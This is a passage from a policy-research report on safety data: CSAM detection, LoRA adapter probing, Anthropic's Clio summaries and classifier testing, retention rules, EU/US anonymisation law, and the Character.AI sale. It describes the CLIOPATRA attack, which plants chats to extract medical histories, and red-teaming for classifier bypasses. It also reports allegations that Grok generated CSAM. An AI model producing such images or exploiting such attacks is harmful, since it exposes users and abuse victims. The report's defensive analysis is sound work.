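The developer can't look at the images the classifier got wrong, so it's hard to tell whether poor lighting, an unusual setting or the child's age caused the errors. Outside researchers can't repeat the test either. The organisation's collection may also lag behind new kinds of material, particularly AI-generated images, and a good score on old images would not be evidence that the classifier detects newer ones.

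Another option is to combine two models trained on lawful images, so neither requires CSAM for training. One estimates whether a picture shows a child, the other detects adult sexual content, and the system flags pictures that trigger both. If each model recognises 90% of what it should and their errors are independent, the system catches only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of CSAM. The actual figure could be much lower, because the sexual content model was trained only on pictures of adults and the age model only on ordinary pictures of children. Measuring it would require real CSAM.

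Combining a sexual content model with an age model is least useful on a pornography site, where nearly every picture triggers the sexual content model and the result depends on the age model alone. If the age model misclassifies 2% of adults as children, a million lawful pictures of adults will produce 20,000 false alarms.

Lawful training images can also raise ethical problems. Suriyakumar and colleagues used three collections of adult pornography. They removed suspected CSAM with Safer, a detection tool from the child protection charity Thorn that combines hash matching with a classifier. They acknowledge that the collections may still include intimate pictures of adults who never consented, and they plan to delete the collections. They call for research on adult content shared with consent.

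Adults can consent to the use of their own childhood photographs, which gives developers a better source of training data for models that estimate age. The My Pictures Matter project at Monash University in Australia, for example, has asked adults to donate photographs of themselves as children. These photographs can teach a model what children look like at different ages, but not how to recognise abuse. Family snapshots probably differ from abuse images in lighting, pose and setting, so a model that estimates ages well in snapshots may do worse on abuse images. Many donated pictures are likely to be decades old, and some may include siblings or friends who haven't agreed to their use.

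### Testing a model without making an image

Suriyakumar and colleagues have developed a way to test models without generating images. It examines LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes to an image generator's weights. People train adapters to specialise a generator in a particular style, person or subject, and then share them online. Offenders use adapters to make CSAM, sometimes of a particular child. Sites that host adapters can't lawfully test a suspicious one by generating images with it.

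An image generator of this kind starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. In the test, called Gaussian probing, a computer installs the adapter and gives the generator random noise but no prompt. At each step, it records the numbers in some of the generator's internal layers. It never converts them into a picture. If *H*(*j*, *t*) is the list of numbers recorded for noise sample *j* at step *t*, the adapter's signature is the average over all *m* samples and *T* steps:

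signature = (1 / *mT*) · Σ *H*(*j*, *t*)

A simple classifier then learns which signatures belong to harmless adapters, which to adapters for adult pornography and which to adapters for CSAM.

The researchers developed the method with a lawful substitute, training 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography and checking that the method could tell them apart. They then tested it on real CSAM adapters, along with about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from CivitAI, a public hosting site. Authorised organisations kept the CSAM adapters throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images.

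The test caught every CSAM adapter in the sample, which covered three widely used generators: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX. Because these numbers are small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 4% for FLUX. These limits assume that the adapters are typical of those in circulation, which outsiders can't check because the researchers withheld how they obtained access to them. Security and computing constraints also limited the researchers to four noise samples for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other two.

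The July 2026 press release says that the method identified CSAM adapters with "100 percent accuracy", but that figure is only the share of CSAM adapters it caught. The method also flagged up to 4.2% of harmless adapters. Some of the adult adapters may have been flagged correctly, because their makers could have included CSAM in the training images.

False alarms matter because hosting sites receive so many uploads. Suppose a site receives 100,000 adapters in a month and 100 of them are for CSAM. If the test catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 999 false alarms, and only about 9% of flagged adapters are for CSAM. If it wrongly flags 4.2%, that share falls to about 2%. A moderator can't lawfully check a flagged adapter by generating an image. The site could block every flagged adapter as a precaution, or refer the most suspicious ones to an authorised organisation.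 In the UK, these organisations could include authorised testers once the defence is available.

The test covers only adapters trained directly on CSAM. It doesn't cover harmless-looking adapters that become dangerous in combination, and the researchers leave open whether anything similar could work on a complete generator. A company about to release a new model therefore can't use it to show that the model is safe. Removing CSAM from the training data doesn't show this either. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite evidence that a generator can combine what it learned separately about children and about adult sexual content.

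*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method that takes less compute and doesn't run the generator. It extracts the main direction of an adapter's changes to each layer and uses these directions to infer what the adapter was trained on.

However, methods that read the weights directly can learn incidental differences between adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested one that seemed to recognise adult adapters partly because their weight changes were larger. When the researchers made all the changes the same size, its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94. The newer method records the directions of the changes but not their sizes, so it should avoid this problem, though it could still pick up other accidental differences in how people train adapters.

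### Survivors whose images are reused

Hash lists and custodial training both depend on someone keeping images of real abuse. The people in those images could not consent as children, and some object strongly to any further use.

In August 2026, a woman sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, under the name Jane Doe. Independent Thought (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Sued For Using Child P\*rn*, quotes a news report on the complaint. It says that men abused Doe in the early 2000s, when she was a preschooler, to make images for sale, and that NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection have since hashed those images. Doe alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and fears that this has made it easier to create more.

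According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the proposed class action also alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM, and uses those images to train it further. These allegations are not court findings.

xAI has taken a position on a related question. In July 2026, before Doe's complaint, it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first case of its kind and notes that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that argued the opposite about who is responsible. In one of them, Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports, new plaintiffs say that tools from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI were used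 to make explicit images of them as children. But xAI's suit against a user concerns what people do with Grok, so it doesn't answer Doe's claim about the training data.

Doe's two main allegations would require different safeguards. A company can remove known images from its training data by checking the data against hash lists, which is the sort of protection that hashing Doe's images was meant to provide. This would not catch CSAM made by the company's own model, because new images have no hash on the list. To keep those images out, the company would have to block them when a user asks for them, or exclude all of its model's sexual images from training.

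Training a classifier to detect abuse is a very different use of these images, because the classifier can't generate images of the child and may help stop the existing ones from spreading. A survivor might still reasonably object that strangers are keeping and using a record of the abuse without asking. Organisations that hold the images could ask the survivors they are in touch with, but some may not want to hear about the images again, and many of the children in them have never been identified.

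## How platforms, laboratories and regulators combine real and synthetic records

Unlike companies whose safety systems depend on CSAM, most companies can lawfully hold the records they need. They can keep some real conversations, use synthetic ones for the rest, and limit who can see each kind.

### Synthetic training data and a real holdout

In the simplest arrangement, a company trains a classifier on synthetic records and checks it against real ones that stay in-house. Anthropic did this with classifiers meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical weapons and the like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how a model generated the training examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. The team then ran the classifiers on real user traffic and published the resulting increase in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, but not the conversations.

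That figure measures false alarms. Ordinary traffic contains too few attempts to make weapons to measure how many the classifiers miss. Anthropic looked for misses by inviting outsiders to attack the system for a reward. A company that wants a holdout set of real cases of a rare harm has to collect them deliberately, and those cases are the most sensitive records it has.

A holdout also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a helpline tests 20 versions of a classifier on the same 200 real reports, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will appear to miss only about 6% by chance. The helpline can avoid this by using one part of the holdout to choose a version and another part to score it once.

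### Summaries of chats that nobody reads

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few users or conversations. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the counts.

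Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on almost 20,000 generated chats whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

Anthropic's privacy promise for Clio is narrower for safety work. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the company uses a different version of Clio to improve its safety systems, and a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results to individual accounts. A safety team needs this link to identify accounts to ban.

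In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams design their own studies, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic ran the analysis, reviewed every description of a group of conversations, and gave the researchers the results but never the conversations themselves. The researchers could publish unflattering findings. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards.

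Mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that the descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in every one. Anthropic therefore advises against using these categories to measure how common a harm is.

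The minimum group size also removes rare cases. If the minimum is 50 conversations and the sample is 250,000, a kind of abuse must make up at least 0.02% of conversations to form its own group. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of a sample of that size, or roughly five conversations. That may be enough to show that such misuse is rare, but it is too few to learn much about the forms it takes.

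Researchers disagree about how private the summaries are. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical chats mixed with real WildChat ones. Their attacker could add chats to the pool and knew a target's age, sex and one symptom. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and its confident answers were almost always right. The attack succeeded less often when the pool was larger.

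Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and pass human review. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified nobody. But they worked from finished summaries, so their audit didn't test an attacker who adds conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

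Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will hide more rare cases. Annamalai and colleagues would prefer a system with a formal guarantee, such as Urania, but such guarantees also hide rare cases. Developers can't train a classifier on summaries from either system, because they leave out the wording and the order of events, but they can learn from them that a new tactic exists and what synthetic examples to generate.

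### How long companies keep flagged conversations

Safety teams also keep whole conversations that a filter has flagged. The periods in the main laboratories' 2025 policies varied widely:

| Company | What it kept | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations flagged as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic | The safety classifiers' scores | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI | Chats that users had deleted | Up to 30 days, with legal and security exceptions |
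| OpenAI | Developers' traffic, logged to detect abuse | Usually up to 30 days |
| Google | Gemini chats that human reviewers had seen, separated from the account | Up to 3 years |

Anthropic's policy also allowed it to train safety models on flagged conversations. These records show real abuse exactly as it occurred, but they include only the abuse that the filter catches.

Longer retention matters most for rare abuse. If users report a new tactic once a month on average, a 30-day log will contain no reports of it about 37% of the time. A two-year log will contain about 24, enough to show a pattern and perhaps to guide a synthetic data generator, but a breach would also expose about 24 people instead of one.

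A company may have to keep records longer than its published retention period. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in the *New York Times*'s copyright case. The duty to preserve new chats ended in late September.

### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to study real records that platforms don't publish. It covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to minors, or the measures that platforms take against those risks.

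A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, and has to show independence from commercial interests, disclose funding and explain how the data will stay secure. If the coordinator in the platform's home country approves the researcher, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 allow the coordinator to require a secure environment, where researchers can analyse records without taking them away. Researchers have to publish their results free of charge.

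In principle, a researcher could use this route to study hateful posts that a platform has removed, which would otherwise be missing from abuse datasets. It doesn't cover helpline conversations or chats from services that the Commission hasn't designated.

These four arrangements protect different people:

| Arrangement | Who sees the real records | What it protects | What it costs in fidelity | Can outsiders check the results? |
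|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data with a real holdout | The staff who label and test | Users whose chats stay out of the training data | Depends on the generator; the holdout shows the loss only for cases it contains | Only if the company lets them in |
| Automated summaries | Nobody in research runs | Individuals, by hiding them in groups | Wording, order of events and rare cases | They can reanalyse the summaries, but not compare them with the chats |
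| Flagged conversations kept whole | Authorised safety staff | Little, apart from limits on access | None for abuse that the filter catches | Usually not |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers | Users, against publication | Little, if the platform supplies full records | Another approved team can, while the platform still has the data |

Only vetted access routinely lets people with no stake in the result examine the real records.

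### When a masked or synthetic record is still personal data

Whether a company can share a synthetic record freely in the EU depends on whether the record counts as personal data. Under the GDPR, it does if it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero for the record to fall outside this definition, but it must be insignificant.

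In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on masked records in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The Court held that such data can be personal for the sender without being personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments and could identify who wrote them.

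The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a helpline sends masked chats to a university that chooses its own research and cannot identify the clients, the chats may be anonymous for the university. If the helpline instead hires a company to label the same chats, they remain personal data for that company too, because the helpline can identify the clients and decides how the company uses the chats.

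The draft is stricter about publication. It lists a person's partners, friends and neighbours among those who might identify them, so the law can take account of someone like Curtis. Anthropic's threat model for its summaries covers only attackers with public information, which leaves out what an ex-partner knows. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify a person, and it does not treat a contractual promise as equal to a legal ban. If even some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder treats the parts separately, and the small share of Anthropic's interviews that Wen and Li traced would be enough to trigger this rule.

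The draft treats data as safely anonymous if no combination of details is unique to one person, nobody can link a record to information held elsewhere, and nobody can infer something about a particular person that depends on that person's data. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. Nearly any detailed account of abuse would fail the first, since its combination of details is unique.

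Under the third criterion, when it is hard to trace how someone reached a conclusion about a person, the Board suggests producing the synthetic data twice, once with that person's record and once without it. If the attacker can learn that Dana found a tracker from the first version but not the second, her record has leaked. If both versions support the conclusion equally well, the conclusion comes from general patterns. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but the draft doesn't give a corresponding value of ε.

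The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that whether synthetic data are anonymous depends on whether someone could infer the original personal data from them. In the EU, making a synthetic corpus is itself a regulated use of the original records. A helpline there needs a legal basis to run a generator on clients' chats, plus a further justification if the chats reveal clients' health or sexuality.

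*Context Is Not a Loophole*, an article in the newsletter digidata, argues that judging data from each holder's perspective can protect people. If masking brings no legal benefit, companies will have less reason to do it and will keep using the identifiable originals. This is a good argument for a controlled transfer to a university, but a much weaker one for a public download, because nobody can say who will receive the data.

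In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not become personal for one holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. Under the Board's draft, by contrast, a likely transfer to such a recipient can make the data personal for the sender too. In October 2026 the Council, which represents member states, agreed to keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The present definition still applies because the Council has yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the camps were far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

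The Council's position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes for AI". If the position becomes law, companies will have one less legal reason to train on synthetic records instead of real ones.

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have a statistical expert determine that an anticipated recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, and document the method and result. Expert determination suits stories and synthetic records better than a checklist, because the expert can run attacks like those in this field's experiments. But the rules set no numerical limit on the risk and don't require the analysis to be published.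 They also mainly cover healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so they don't apply to most chatbot companies.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, shows what can happen to real records when a company fails. Users often talk to a character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale.

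Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for handling Character.ai users' data, but the company's standard sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 16 November, a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, signed a $10 million offer. The deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be moved without asking users for consent again, and the promises about users' privacy would end when the deal closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

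Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case. The data cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They include sexual conversations, confidences shared with characters posing as therapists, and risk scores for users whom the company had flagged. Such scores can be sensitive even without the text that led to them, which is a reason to worry about keeping classifier scores for years.

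The attorneys general quote a promise in Character.AI's privacy policy not to sell personal information, but ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a clause that allows disclosure in a sale of company assets. A similar clause helped the genetic testing company 23andMe sell customer data in bankruptcy. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that 23andMe's policy had warned customers since 2007 that their data might be sold. An independent privacy ombudsman recommended asking each customer to opt in, but the court let the sale proceed, according to Midpage's *Chrome Holding Co*. That decision doesn't bind the Delaware court in Character.AI's case.

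Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, but that no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to close it around the end of the month.

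Excluding minors' accounts removes much of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. A child who registered as an adult may still be in the data, and adults' chats can describe children. The announcement doesn't commit the company to deleting the excluded chats. The buyer also gets the AI models, and any that Character.AI trained on minors' conversations could contain traces of those conversations.

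Synthetic stand-ins couldn't have solved the main problem, because users who want to continue a conversation need the real one. They are more useful when a buyer wants only the data. In another bankruptcy, Spirit Airlines selected Google as the winning bidder for a lot labelled "Deidentified Data", according to PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026). But the label doesn't show how well the identities were removed, and chats would still contain users' stories after their identities were removed.

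### Deletion, detection and consent

Privacy advocates who want companies to delete real records can point to the sale of Character.AI. Access controls and contracts work only if whoever holds the data next upholds them, and a user's records may end up with a company that didn't exist when the user shared them. Masking works only if future attackers are no better than today's. Deletion avoids both risks because nobody can sell, subpoena or steal a conversation that no longer exists, and a company can set a deletion date before it knows that anything will go wrong.

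Safety teams reply that a company that deletes all its real records can't tell what abuse it is missing. New kinds of abuse first appear in real conversations, and a generator can't be relied on to invent them. Without real records, a developer also can't check whether a synthetic test has become too easy. Early deletion can hurt victims too, if it removes evidence linking one offender's messages to several children.

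This is a convincing case for keeping some records, but not for keeping all of them. A holdout needs perhaps a few thousand labelled conversations, whereas Character.AI had the histories of more than 21 million accounts. A team looking for unfamiliar abuse has to search beyond what its filter flagged, but it can often search recent traffic, keep what it finds and let the rest expire.

Some survivors' groups want consent and a say, and they object to both sides deciding for them. Some survivors would want every copy deleted, while others would want their account to help catch the next offender, a choice that automatic deletion takes away. Accepting terms of service during a crisis is poor evidence of either wish. A company could ask again later, through a support organisation, and let people withdraw. The Human Line Project's work with Moore and colleagues shows that some people who were harmed,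 or their relatives, will share very long records for a purpose they understand. Survivors who share no records could still help decide which kinds of abuse a test must cover and how many missed cases are acceptable.

Relying on consent can reduce fidelity, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse or never reply, who were the large majority in the Australian chatbot trial. It is also unclear whose consent should count, since a record of abuse nearly always involves someone else. If everyone in the record had to agree, Curtis could veto the use of Dana's report. If only Dana had to agree, her sister would have no say, so an editor would still need to disguise the sister before anyone outside the helpline read the report.
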